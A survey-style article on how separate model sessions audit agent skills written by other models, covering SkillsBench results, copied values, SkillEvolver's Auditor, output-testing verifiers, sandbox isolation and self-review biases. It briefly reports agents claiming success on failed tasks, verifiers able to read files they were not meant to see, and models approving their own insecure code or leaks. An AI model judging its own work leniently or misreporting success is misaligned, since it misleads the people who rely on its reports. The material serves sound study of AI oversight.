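# Independent auditing of AI-written instructions by a fresh model session

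## Instructions that AI systems write for other AI systems, and how they fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step it reads a file, runs a command or calls another program, then uses the result to choose the next step. Agents do better at specialised work when they have a written procedure for it. These procedures are usually written as skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Language models can write and revise skills themselves, which raises the question of who checks the text before other agents act on it.

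Independent auditing is one way to address these failures. The model session that wrote the skill (the author) passes it to a separate session (the auditor), which either accepts the skill or sends it back. The auditor is a fresh session whose context contains only the text the system gives it, so it sees the skill but not the conversation in which the author produced it. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented auditor, which is part of a system that writes skills and revises them after other agents have tried them. Auditors are one kind of isolated verifier, a checking session that cannot see the author's context. Some isolated verifiers test what a skill produces and never read its text. Most of the evidence on how reliable such checks are comes from this wider group.

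### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The open standard for the format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The rest is instructions in ordinary prose, with no fixed layout. Optional subfolders hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents, and assets such as templates. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills. Of the roughly 767,000 they managed to download, 60% consisted of one file. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long, a token being a word or part of one.

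Agents load skills in stages, because everything they read takes up context. At start-up, an agent reads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills, about 100 tokens each. If a description fits the task, the agent reads that skill's body, which the standard recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. It gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. When a user wants a form filled in, the agent reads SKILL.md, follows a pointer there to a second file about forms, and can run a ready-made script that lists the form's fields. Because the agent chooses skills by their descriptions, it may never open a good body that has a poor description.

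A skill changes what an agent reads without changing the underlying model. The main alternative, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that builds a commercial skill service at the company Zep, objects that fine-tuning needs new training rounds whenever a process changes, ties the result to one model, and is hard to inspect or undo. A skill can be audited by reading because it is plain text, which a person or another model can check line by line. But a faulty skill can also do more harm because any compatible agent can load the same file.

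### Two ways for a model to write one

The quickest way to get instructions from a model is to name a topic and let it write down what it already knows. The official Agent Skills guidance describes this as a common mistake, because the result tends to be advice like "handle errors appropriately" when the agent needs to know the quirks of a particular database.

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such skills add so little. Guo and colleagues had each of six models write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing an expert's skill on the same subject. They then split the expert's skill into items (a list entry, a paragraph, a block of code) and counted how many of the ten model-written skills contained each item. The models also rewrote the expert's skill thirty times over, with no task to try it on and no test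 results. The rewriting preserved 84.2% of the items that all ten model-written skills contained, but 23.1% of the items that none contained. After the rewriting, agents' pass rates on SkillsBench, a collection of test tasks, fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Restoring the lost items that the models had never written unprompted recovered most of the lost pass rate, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items. Much of an expert skill's value therefore lies in material the model would not have written, which is missing from skills that a model writes from its own knowledge.

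The other way is to let agents attempt an example task, called the training task, and write the skill from what happened. Each attempt produces a trace, which records the messages, commands, results and, if someone has labelled it, whether the attempt succeeded. The author can compare successful traces with failed ones and write down the differences. Labels may be wrong, since an agent can report success on a task it failed. Chalef and colleagues therefore store the agent's report separately from any confirmation by a tool, a person or an outside system.

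Traces seem to help a good deal. *SkillRevise* (2026) describes a system that starts from a model-written skill and repairs it after failed runs. It reports that GPT-5.5 solved 79 of 206 tasks without a skill, 78 with a skill written in one pass, and 115 after up to three rounds of repair. The gain does not come from extra attempts alone. On the 86 of these tasks that come from SkillsBench, the full method solved 53, while three rounds of free rewriting from the same kind of feedback solved 33. But the main comparison tests each skill on the same task that guided its repair, so it does not show how well the skill would work on other tasks of the same kind.

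### What SkillsBench found

SkillsBench provides the most detailed measurement of model-written skills. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Each task runs in its own sealed software environment with fixed data, and a test script decides whether the agent passed. In one task, the agent must use US streamflow records to identify gauging stations at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time, while agents given a human-written skill that named the standard method for estimating flood frequencies passed 68.5% of the time.

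Li and colleagues compare agents that have no skill, a human-written skill, or a skill that the agent's own model wrote. Human-written skills must teach how to solve a class of problems, and reviewers reject any that give away the answer. Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness (the software that connects the model to files and tools), the human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

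In the self-written condition, one session receives the task and a guide to writing skills, and is told to write a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempts the task with that skill. Li and colleagues tested this condition on three of the pairings, and in all three the agents did worse than with no skill.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
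| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

For each pairing, between 3 and 8 of the 261 planned runs produced no score, but the deficit would remain even if all of them had passed. It is less clear how much of the deficit comes from bad text. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs, chosen for their extreme results. In the Codex and Gemini group, the agent never opened the self-written skill in ten of twelve runs. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the attempt before the solving session produced anything. An auditor that only reads the text could not have prevented either problem. In other runs, the agent opened the skill and made an error by following it, and a careful reader might have helped in those cases.

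Other studies found that one-pass skills have an effect closer to zero than to minus ten points. In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) report no measurable gain from model-written skills on SkillsBench, compared with a gain of 16.2 points from human-written ones. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested 56 data-science tasks and found no significant gain across nine model configurations. A control text of the same length did about as well as the skill. In finance, *FinSkillBench* (2026) found a similar result when the agent had only twelve turns to write the skill, reload it and solve the task.

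An earlier version of SkillsBench had a single session write the skills and then solve the task, so older papers quote different figures for it. *OpenSkill* (2026) reproduces that prompt and also tests a more elaborate one that requires the model to reread the task and check that its skills cover every requirement. With this self-check, the pass rate was 30.7%, about the same as with no skill.

Across the five models in *SkillRevise*, one-pass skills raised the total number of solved tasks from 263 to 287 out of 1,030. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, rising from 49 to 62. GPT-5.5 wrote the skills for all five models, so they may have given the other models knowledge they lacked, while GPT-5.5 learned nothing new from its own text.

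### Three faults in the text

Some of what goes wrong is visible on the page, at least in principle. Three faults matter most for auditing.

- **Claims without support.** For a task about a 3D scan, a self-written SkillsBench skill warned agents that the coordinates were in millimetres, an assumption that put the computed mass out by a factor of a thousand.
- **Values copied from the training task.** For a task about repairing a web page, another self-written skill listed that page's faulty components by name, along with every identifier that the test script would check.
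- **Knowledge that the author never wrote down.** An early SkillEvolver skill for anonymising papers told agents to follow a strategy that relied on a helper script, but the author had left the script out of the folder.

A skill without the first fault is grounded, meaning a reader can trace each of its claims to something in the recorded runs. Grounding depends more on evidence than on truth. Ten days after the 3D-scan runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, but the skill had still presented a guess as a fact. A skill without the third fault is self-contained, meaning an agent can apply it without knowing anything that only the author knew.

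Copied values, or instance-specific constants, are details such as filenames, field names and numbers that are right only for the training task. Agent Skills gives the example of a database query. One version of the instructions tells the agent to join two named tables and keep the rows for the region EMEA. The better version tells it to read the database's schema, find the relevant tables and apply the filters the user asked for. A value copied from a trace may also be a customer's name or a password, a risk that Chalef and colleagues list first among the threats to their service.

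### Why the training task cannot expose copied values

Suppose the training task is to total a column in a file called march.xlsx. One skill has the agent open march.xlsx and add up column F. Another has it list the files, read the headers and add up the column that holds the amounts. Both give the right total because the file name and column copied into the first skill are correct for the training task, so no number of tests on that task can distinguish them. Grounding the skill in successful traces doesn't help either, because "march.xlsx" appears in every one, which makes the instruction to open it look like the best supported in the skill.

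Li and colleagues describe the web-page skill as an answer key. Its author wrote it in the environment where the grading took place, and agents using it passed every run, while agents using the human-written skill passed none.

To expose the copying, developers need a held-out task, which is a task of the same kind with different files and values that they keep back to test the finished skill. *Trace2Skill* (2026) states the requirement formally. Let P(S, D) be the pass rate of a fixed model using skill S on a set of tasks D. The system builds a new skill S′ from traces of one set of tasks, and S′ counts as an improvement on the old skill S only if P(S′, D) > P(S, D) on a set D that shares no task with the first. In SkillEvolver, the held-out task also has different filenames and data from the training task, so a skill that depends on a copied filename fails because that file does not exist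 in the held-out task.

Rules can be as specific to one task as filenames. Zhang and colleagues developed a form-filling skill on a medical intake form and tested it on a form for a California small claims court. The skill told agents to leave a field empty unless the case description mentioned it. That rule is sensible for the medical form, but the court form requires the applicant to tick "no" for some items that the description doesn't mention. Agents passed all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with it. Another round of revision on the medical form reinforced the rule.

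Many evaluations do not test whether instructions transfer to new tasks. The main benchmarks in Chalef and colleagues, for example, test weaker models only on tasks that a stronger model has already attempted, and show gains of 4.5 to 18.8 points. *Evidence Over Plans* (2026) tested transfer by generating 300 variants of its tasks that kept the workflow but changed the specific contents. On these variants, its skills kept an advantage of 3.3 to 5% over the baseline.

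### Counting a gate's mistakes

An auditor acts as a gate that either lets a skill through or sends it back. It can err by letting through a faulty skill (a false acceptance) or by sending back a sound one (a false rejection).

In an invented example, 20 of 100 skills are faulty and 80 are sound. The gate sends back 24 skills, 16 faulty and 8 sound, and lets the other 76 through. Its 4 false acceptances are 20% of the faulty skills, and its 8 false rejections are 10% of the sound ones.

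Many studies report precision and recall instead. Both depend on what the study has set out to find. Precision is the share of the gate's finds that are correct, and recall is the share of everything there was to find that the gate found. F1 combines the two into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and it is high only when both are. The same 100 verdicts give two quite different sets of scores:

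| | If the target is faulty skills | If the target is sound skills |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16 of 24 = 67% | 72 of 76 = 95% |
| Recall | 16 of 20 = 80% | 72 of 80 = 90% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

"Recall" means the share of errors caught in some studies and the share of good work passed in others, so the two figures are not comparable. A gate that accepted all 100 skills without checking them would have a recall of zero under the first definition, but a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89 under the second.

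## How the audit is run, from inputs to verdict

SkillEvolver calls its Auditor at the end of a cycle in which agents attempt the training task and the author edits the skill. The Auditor's evidence comes from that cycle, so how the author sets up the runs limits what the Auditor can judge.

### One cycle in SkillEvolver

The author is an ordinary command-line agent, such as Claude Code, that has loaded a skill about writing skills. It first plans four runs of the training task and writes a strategy file with a different approach for each run, which a fresh agent then follows. Zhang and colleagues use strategy files rather than more random sampling because agents varied only by sampling tend to share one overall plan and differ only in wording and tool calls. To avoid this, the author checks that no two strategies agree on all the major decisions, such as which software library to use or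 how to read an ambiguous instruction.

A second check deals with copied values. The author marks each concrete value in the training task as either the same in every task of this kind or one that may change. For every value that may change, at least one strategy must have the agent work it out during the run. In the earlier spreadsheet example, at least one agent must list the files and find the right one, while the others could open march.xlsx by name. This gives the author at least one trace of a general method to learn from.

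No skill exists yet in the first cycle, so each agent receives only a stub pointing to its strategy file. In the second cycle, each agent receives a new strategy followed by the current skill. The new strategies target weaknesses that the author saw in the first cycle. The full system stops after two cycles.

Each run produces a trace τ and a score y, which on SkillsBench is simply pass or fail. The author compares the two groups of traces:

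Δ = φ(τ⁺) \ φ(τ⁻)

Here φ(τ⁺) is the set of relevant features in the successful traces, φ(τ⁻) is the set in the failed ones, and the backslash removes from the first set anything also in the second. A language model extracts these features, so Δ contains only the differences it identifies. In the first cycle, the author looks for what the successful agents knew that the others didn't. In the second, it looks for places where the skill misled the agents or left something out.

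The author can miss an important difference between successful and failed runs. In a task about formatting slides, one of the four runs passed. The failed runs all lacked automatically numbered bullets, and the author wrote a detailed skill about those. The successful agent had also centred the text, on line 634 of a 926-line trace, but the author left this out. All three runs on the held-out task then failed the test for centred titles. An auditor that only traces the skill's claims back to the runs would not catch this omission, because the skill contains no claim about centring to trace.

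The author then turns the differences into an edit, S′ = Patch(S, Δ), where S is the current skill and S′ the edited one, leaving out anything a model would probably know from training. The first edit creates the skill and can include code from the successful runs. The second changes only what the latest comparison showed to be wrong or missing, so guidance that already works stays in place.

### The verdict and what follows from it

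SkillEvolver now opens a clean session for the Auditor. The Auditor receives the edited skill, the task instruction, the training data and the four labelled traces, but not the held-out data or the author's conversation. Zhang and colleagues write the audit as a function:

(a, E) = Audit(S′, T, {(τ₁, y₁), …, (τ₄, y₄)})

T is the training task, and each pair is a trace with its score. In the result, a is the decision to accept or reject, and E is a list of named violations. The Auditor looks for violations using nine checks, which cover copied values, unsupported claims and instructions that another agent might never use. For instance, if the spreadsheet skill told agents to open march.xlsx, a would be "reject" and E would contain an entry for the copied filename.

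The Auditor lists the violations because a rejection alone wouldn't tell the author what to fix. The next edit targets each violation, along with any failures that turn up in the next four runs. If the audit is clean, S′ replaces S as the current skill. The loop ends when the Auditor finds no defect and the latest traces show nothing left to fix, or when the system has used up its cycles.

The traces always come from before the edit. In the first cycle, the agents had no skill. In the second cycle, they used the first version of the skill, while the Auditor judges the second version. The Auditor can therefore check whether the earlier runs support a new instruction, but it has no record of any agent following that instruction.

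### Whether the audit can block a skill

The SkillEvolver paper gives two accounts of what the verdict does. According to the main text, only a clean audit promotes a skill, and the author picks the final version from the accepted ones. The pseudocode in the appendix gives the audit much less power:

- The author copies the first version to the output folder as a fallback as soon as it has written it, before any audit.
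- The audit serves only as part of a stopping rule. The loop ends early if the audit is clean and at least three of the four latest runs passed.
- The author picks the final skill from all versions, including any that the Auditor rejected.

In the pseudocode, the part of the loop that contains the audit runs R − 1 times, where R is the number of cycles. With two cycles, it runs once and then ends, and both versions go forward whatever the Auditor decides, so the verdict has no effect unless the author considers it in the final choice. With one cycle, it never runs, so there is no audit, although the main text lists one among the steps of the one-cycle version.

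This matters more because no agent tries the second version before the author makes its choice. Zhang and colleagues count 13 runs per task: four without a skill, four with the first version, and five on the held-out task with the final choice. The main text lists the training pass rate as one basis for the author's choice, but no agent has used the second version on the training task. So the audit is the only independent check on the second version before the held-out test.

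The pseudocode may be a loose summary. Elsewhere in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues write that any violation of a critical check forces a repair in the next cycle, which fits the main text better. But if a skill fails its audit in the last cycle, no cycle is left for the repair. SkillEvolver is itself a skill, so the author's session runs the whole loop from written instructions, and the gate works only if that session acts on the verdict. It is unclear from the paper which account matches the reported runs.

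### Verifiers that test what a skill produces

Most other isolated verifiers look at the results of using a skill. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the author writes a skill and then uses it to do the training task. A separate session receives the task, the input files and the output files, and writes tests for the outputs. If any test fails, this verifier sends the author the failures, with likely causes and suggested fixes. The author then revises the skill while the tests stay the same.

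Once the outputs pass every test, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the verifier writes harder tests without learning what went wrong, and the author tries again. The system allows up to five rounds of hidden tests per task and needed 2.4 on average.

*OpenSkill* describes a related system for cases where no hidden tests are available during development. The system first searches the web for material the author can use to write the skill. It then searches for facts to check the outputs against, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a published reference value. The verifier writes a test script using these facts and its own calculations from the input files, and an ordinary program counts the passes. The author receives the list of failed tests and must repair the skill's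 scripts, since the system forbids it to edit the outputs directly. If a model judges that a failure comes from missing knowledge, the system searches again. The system allows three rounds of repair.

In both systems, the author produces the outputs that the verifier tests, so good outputs may depend on information the author had but never wrote into the skill. The hidden tests in CoEvoSkills can reveal this gap because they follow a fresh run. OpenSkill has no fresh run until the final evaluation, when the skill can no longer be repaired.

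*Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes reSolve, a system that separates writing a skill from using it. When the skill's author has finished, reSolve freezes the skill folder and discards the conversation, the tool history and the modified files. A new agent receives the frozen folder in a fresh container (a sealed software environment) and attempts the task from the original files. A verifier then writes executable checks, for example that a results table has the required columns or that a number is physically reasonable. The skill's score is the share of checks that pass, and the skill's author receives descriptions of the failures.

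reSolve uses this score to rank skills and leaves acceptance to the benchmark's hidden grader. It starts with four candidate skills, keeps the two with the highest scores, and asks for two revisions of each. It can do this twice, which makes at most twelve candidates. The search stops as soon as one of them gets full marks from the hidden grader. In the main experiments, the author could also read the human-written skill for the task, so reSolve was mostly improving expert work.

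*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies an auditor to long computer tasks that need not involve a skill. A manager session divides the task into subtasks and writes a contract for each, with a goal, completion criteria and limits on what may change. An executor session does the work and reports on it. The auditor then inspects the files, programs or screen and decides whether the subtask is complete, incomplete or blocked. It also rates the integrity of the work as clean, suspect or in violation. The manager records a requirement as complete only if a clean audit supports it, whatever the executor reported. The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the system's tokens, depending on the benchmark.

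### What each verifier receives

| Verifier | Receives | Does not receive | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillEvolver's Auditor | Skill text and scripts, task, training data, labelled traces | Author's conversation, held-out data | Accept or reject, with named violations |
| CoEvoSkills verifier | Task, input files, outputs, its own earlier tests | Author's reasoning, skill text and code, hidden tests | Test results, likely causes, suggested fixes |
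| OpenSkill verifier | Task, input files, outputs, facts from the web, its own earlier tests and failures | Author's conversation, reasoning and code, hidden tests | Test results, sometimes with a diagnosis |
| reSolve's "blind" verifier | Task, a digest of the working files that includes the skill and a fresh agent's outputs | Hidden tests, reference answers, the grader's code and feedback | A score and descriptions of failed checks |
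| LongHorizon-Harness auditor | Task, recorded progress, contract, relevant earlier audits, executor's report, read-only access to the results | Executor's full trace and reasoning | Ratings of completion and integrity, with evidence |

Access to the text lets SkillEvolver's Auditor find faults that cause no failure on the training task. In the march.xlsx example, it can find the filename in the text and compare it with the training data. However, reading the text does not show how an agent will behave when it uses the edited skill, because an instruction that looks clear may still lead an agent to the wrong step.

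Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, apply a similar text review to software development. Before their agents write any code, a critic session compares the design documents with the specification and a list of required features. The main session revises the documents until the critic has no further objections. Like SkillEvolver's Auditor, the critic can find a contradiction before anyone acts on it, but it has no results to test.

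By contrast, the CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill verifiers don't see the skill text, so they can't accept an output merely because the author's explanation sounds reasonable. But they need some way to work out the right answer, and they may get it wrong.

In one CoEvoSkills task, the verifier's check was first too loose and then too strict. The author had to find a planet's orbital period from measurements of a star's brightness. The verifier made its own estimate and accepted any answer within 1% of it. The skill passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but failed the hidden tests, which required a period correct to five decimal places. Later the author switched to a more accurate method and got 3.24156 days. The verifier, now comparing the figures more strictly, marked this as an error because its own less accurate method gave 3.24158.

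reSolve's verifier can compare the skill with the outputs of an agent that knew nothing else about the author's work. If the skill promises a results file and the file is missing, the verifier has both facts in front of it. The name "blind" refers only to the hidden grader, so this verifier is less isolated from the author than the ones in CoEvoSkills and OpenSkill. It also has to infer the requirements from the task and the files, and can miss a condition that only the grader tests.

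The LongHorizon-Harness auditor can check more than how a result looks. In one task, an agent had to apply the correct style to 15 headings in a document. Text can look like a heading without having that style, so the auditor opened the document's underlying code and confirmed all 15. The auditor's weak point is the contract. Ma and colleagues point out that if the manager misreads what the task requires, the system can confidently verify a wrong answer.

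### How the systems enforce isolation

All these verifiers run in their own sessions, so they don't see the author's conversation. But a verifier that can run commands may still open any file it can access, including notes or code it was not meant to see.

SkillEvolver limits access with a small program that checks every tool call before it runs. The program refuses any path outside the current run's folder, and it follows links to their real location so that they can't lead out of the folder. This blocks access to the held-out task, its tests and the human-written skill. But the same limit applies to the whole run, so the program doesn't separate the author from the Auditor. If the author leaves notes in the shared folder, only the Auditor's instructions and the choice of files passed to it keep those notes out of the audit.

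In OpenSkill, the hidden tests and solutions stay on the host machine, outside the container in which the agents work. The author and the verifier share that container. The *OpenSkill* paper states that only separate sessions and prompts isolate the two, with no sandbox to restrict which files the verifier can open. The verifier doesn't receive the author's code, but it could search the container for it.

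The folder layout may make it easy for the verifier to read the author's scripts. CoEvoSkills prompts the author to save skills in a subfolder of /app/environment/, the folder that also holds the input data. OpenSkill's verifier is allowed to read everything under /app/environment/. If OpenSkill keeps its skills in the same place, as its similar naming scheme suggests, that permission covers the author's scripts. The verifier's prompt would not rule this out either, since it allows the verifier to use the task instruction and "environment files".

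reSolve enforces a stricter separation between the author and the agent that tries the skill, because only the frozen folder passes from one to the other. It also protects the outputs from the verifier by running the checks on a temporary copy. LongHorizon-Harness gives its auditor read-only tools and monitors the relevant files during the audit. If anything changes, the system records a violation, and the manager cannot use that report to mark work as complete.

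Restricting a model's access to files does not remove what it learned in training. Shafique and colleagues had agents write new versions of well-known Linux programs and barred them from running the originals or reading their source code. They acknowledge that the model may already have known something about those programs. An auditor that saw a public benchmark task in training could know the expected answer without opening any forbidden file.

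### Where the author's view still gets through

The skill's text is one way the author's reasoning can reach the auditor. If the author writes, "Use column F, because the amounts are always there," the auditor sees both the copied value and the author's reason for trusting it. SkillEvolver's Auditor and reSolve's verifier are both exposed to this, since they read the text. Removing all explanations before the audit would not be a good solution, because agents may need them to apply the skill properly.

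Traces can also reflect the author's view. In SkillEvolver, each agent reads a strategy written by the author before it starts the task, so the runs the Auditor uses as evidence depend on the author's ideas about which approaches are worth trying. If all four strategies share a mistaken assumption, the traces may appear to support it. When the traces leave a question open, the author can also read the tests for the training task and, if necessary, the reference solution. The skill may then include what the author learned there, with no sign of where it came from.

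LongHorizon-Harness deliberately gives the auditor the executor's report. The auditor uses it to find the relevant files and windows, and must then confirm the result for itself. This saves time, but it may direct the auditor's attention to the parts of the work the executor thought worth mentioning.

A verifier that works over several rounds can also repeat its own mistakes. The CoEvoSkills verifier starts each new set of tests from the previous one, and OpenSkill's verifier receives its earlier script and list of failures. This lets them build on useful tests and repair broken ones, but a wrong assumption in the first script can carry over too, and the author may change a correct skill to fit it. Ma and colleagues describe a similar risk with recorded progress, where the auditor may confirm an outdated state if new information from the user doesn't replace old evidence.

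reSolve avoids this by writing new checks for every candidate. The cost is that two skills face different tests, so a higher score may only mean that the checks were easier. Liu and colleagues accept this because they use the score only to decide which candidates to develop further.

Hidden tests can also leak information when nobody sees their contents. Each pass-or-fail result shows whether the system's latest attempt was good enough, and CoEvoSkills can receive up to five of these results per task. The *OpenSkill* paper is inconsistent about whether its system gets this kind of feedback. It says the system never runs the hidden tests while creating a skill, but also that the verifier's later rounds use a single pass-or-fail result derived from them. The paper does not explain where that result would come from if the tests never ran.

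## Whether a fresh session finds what the author missed

A fresh auditor doesn't know what the author learned while writing the skill, including which approaches failed and why. Giving up that knowledge makes sense only if authors are poor judges of their own work in ways that a new session avoids. An author may stick to its earlier decisions, go easy on its own text, overlook details in a long conversation, or read into the skill things it remembers but never wrote down. The evidence on these problems comes from models that graded answers, reviewed code or corrected arithmetic, not from auditors of skills.

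### Anchoring on earlier decisions

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the UN. They answered 25% if the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% if it had stopped at 65. An author that settled on column F early in its work might similarly tend to stick with that choice when it reviews the finished spreadsheet skill.

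*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models anchor on an earlier verdict. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which was a random number below the threshold. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell most, by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points across all models, compared with roughly 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

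The same thing happened with a company's classification data, where the models chose a category instead of a score. An earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the models to disregard the earlier verdict reduced the overall shift in scores.

The models in this experiment anchored on scores they hadn't produced. A new session therefore doesn't prevent anchoring if the system passes it an old verdict, as OpenSkill does when its verifier receives its earlier list of failures. The experiment also doesn't show how strongly an author anchors on its own decisions, which come with reasons and may well be right.

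Other results on anchoring are mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews several of them. One study of price negotiations found less anchoring in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Another found that stronger GPT models still anchored after being told to ignore the number.

### Leniency towards its own text

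Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model is slower to correct an error in its own reply. Tsui put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and then let the model continue. A model that corrected the mistake only in the user's message must have been able to recognise it. The "blind spot" measures how much accuracy the model loses when the error appears to be its own:

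blind spot = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message)

For instance, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 40% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to faulty steps in longer solutions.

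Tsui planted these errors, so the 64.5% figure is not the rate at which models miss their own mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one to the model as if it came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This test is closer to an auditor's task of finding the errors an author left in. The result suggests that attributing a model's errors to a user helps it catch only a small share of those it missed, at least for the mathematical and factual errors tested.

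Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A version of Llama 70B trained to reason solved 92% of school maths problems when the error was in its own reply and 89% when it was in the user's message. The model it was built from had a blind spot of 69% on the same problems. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary training examples rarely show a model correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the non-reasoning models' blind spot by 89%. The models that write skills today are mostly reasoning models, so this weakness probably matters less than you would expect from the headline figure.

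Reasoning does not remove every form of leniency, however. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as code patches and emails. A model saw the action either in a new context or as part of the conversation in which it had produced that action. For the code patches, a test suite established which ones worked. The researchers then measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen good patch scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one:

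| Where the model rates its patch | Probability that the good patch scores higher |
|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 |
| Next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

The models mainly overrated the bad patches. In a setting where hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, it was up to five times more likely to approve a patch when it judged the patch as its own earlier work. In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

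Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model in a new context that it had written the patch typically changed its average score by no more than half a point out of ten. The leniency came from the conversation, so a new session should remove it even if the auditor knows that the same model wrote the skill. This is the strongest evidence for a fresh session, because the action stayed the same and only its place in the conversation changed. The tasks were short, though, and did not include long agent sessions like those that produce skills.

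A related problem, self-preference bias, remains in a new session. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines it as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. Earlier work that Khullar and colleagues review traced this bias to familiarity. Models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, as a model's own text is. Another study found that models also favour the output of related models. An auditor that runs on the author's model may therefore find an instruction convincing because the auditor would have worded it the same way. Self-preference can also be harmless when a strong model prefers its own answers because they are better.

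### Long conversations and remembered details

By the time the author finishes writing a skill, it may have read the task, several long traces and its own drafts. A fresh session can start without the drafts and abandoned ideas. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, argues that a verifier can do better than the original agent even when both use the same model, partly because the verifier can focus on particular claims.

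A fresh session can still have a long context. SkillEvolver's Auditor receives four traces, and the slide-formatting trace in which the author overlooked the centred text had 926 lines. An auditor reading four traces that long could overlook the same line. A system can reduce this risk by asking the auditor narrow questions, such as whether any trace supports the instruction to use column F, instead of asking for a general opinion of the skill.

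An author may also miss things because of what it remembers, even if it has no bias. If it has just used a helper script, such as the one for anonymising papers, it may not notice that the script is missing from the skill folder. A fresh session has only the folder, so it is more likely to notice.

A fresh session is best at finding missing information that no model could know in advance, such as the location of a file. If the skill leaves out a standard step in statistics, an auditor may fill it in from its training without noticing the gap. The skill then passes the audit, but a weaker agent that doesn't know the step may fail.

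### Fresh and same-session review compared

The most direct test of a fresh session is an experiment on a method called Cross-Context Review. Song Tae-Eun published it in early 2026 and later corrected the results. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the corrected figures and adds reviewers from other developers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model inserted five errors into each artifact, 150 in total. One error caused a business-day calculator to count Saturdays as working days. The model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

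| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 | p, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Same session as the writing | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Second look in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

Precision and recall refer to the planted errors. Song calculated F1 for each review and averaged the results, so the F1 column differs slightly from what the other two columns would give. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good, adjusted for the three comparisons.

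Only the second look in the same session was clearly worse than a fresh session. The ordinary same-session review did about as well as the fresh session and found slightly more of the planted errors, but the fresh session had a slightly higher F1 because it raised fewer false alarms.

The two kinds of review also found much the same errors. To compare two reviews, Song divided the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. This overlap averaged 60% between a fresh session and a same-session review, and 52% between two fresh sessions. If a fresh session noticed errors the author systematically missed, the first figure should have been lower than the second.

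#### Why the first version looked stronger

Fresh sessions had an F1 of 37.2% in one of the three runs, and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, where they did not rank first among the four conditions in either. The paper's first version based its main test on the run with the 37.2% score and concluded that a fresh session clearly beats same-session review. Many summaries still report that conclusion.

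Song also removed one run of the same-session reviews after checking the records. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were the reviewer's unedited output. The run had the lowest score of the three, so removing it raised the same-session average from 24.5% to 27.1%. Raw output is missing for the other same-model reviews too, and Song describes them as unverified.

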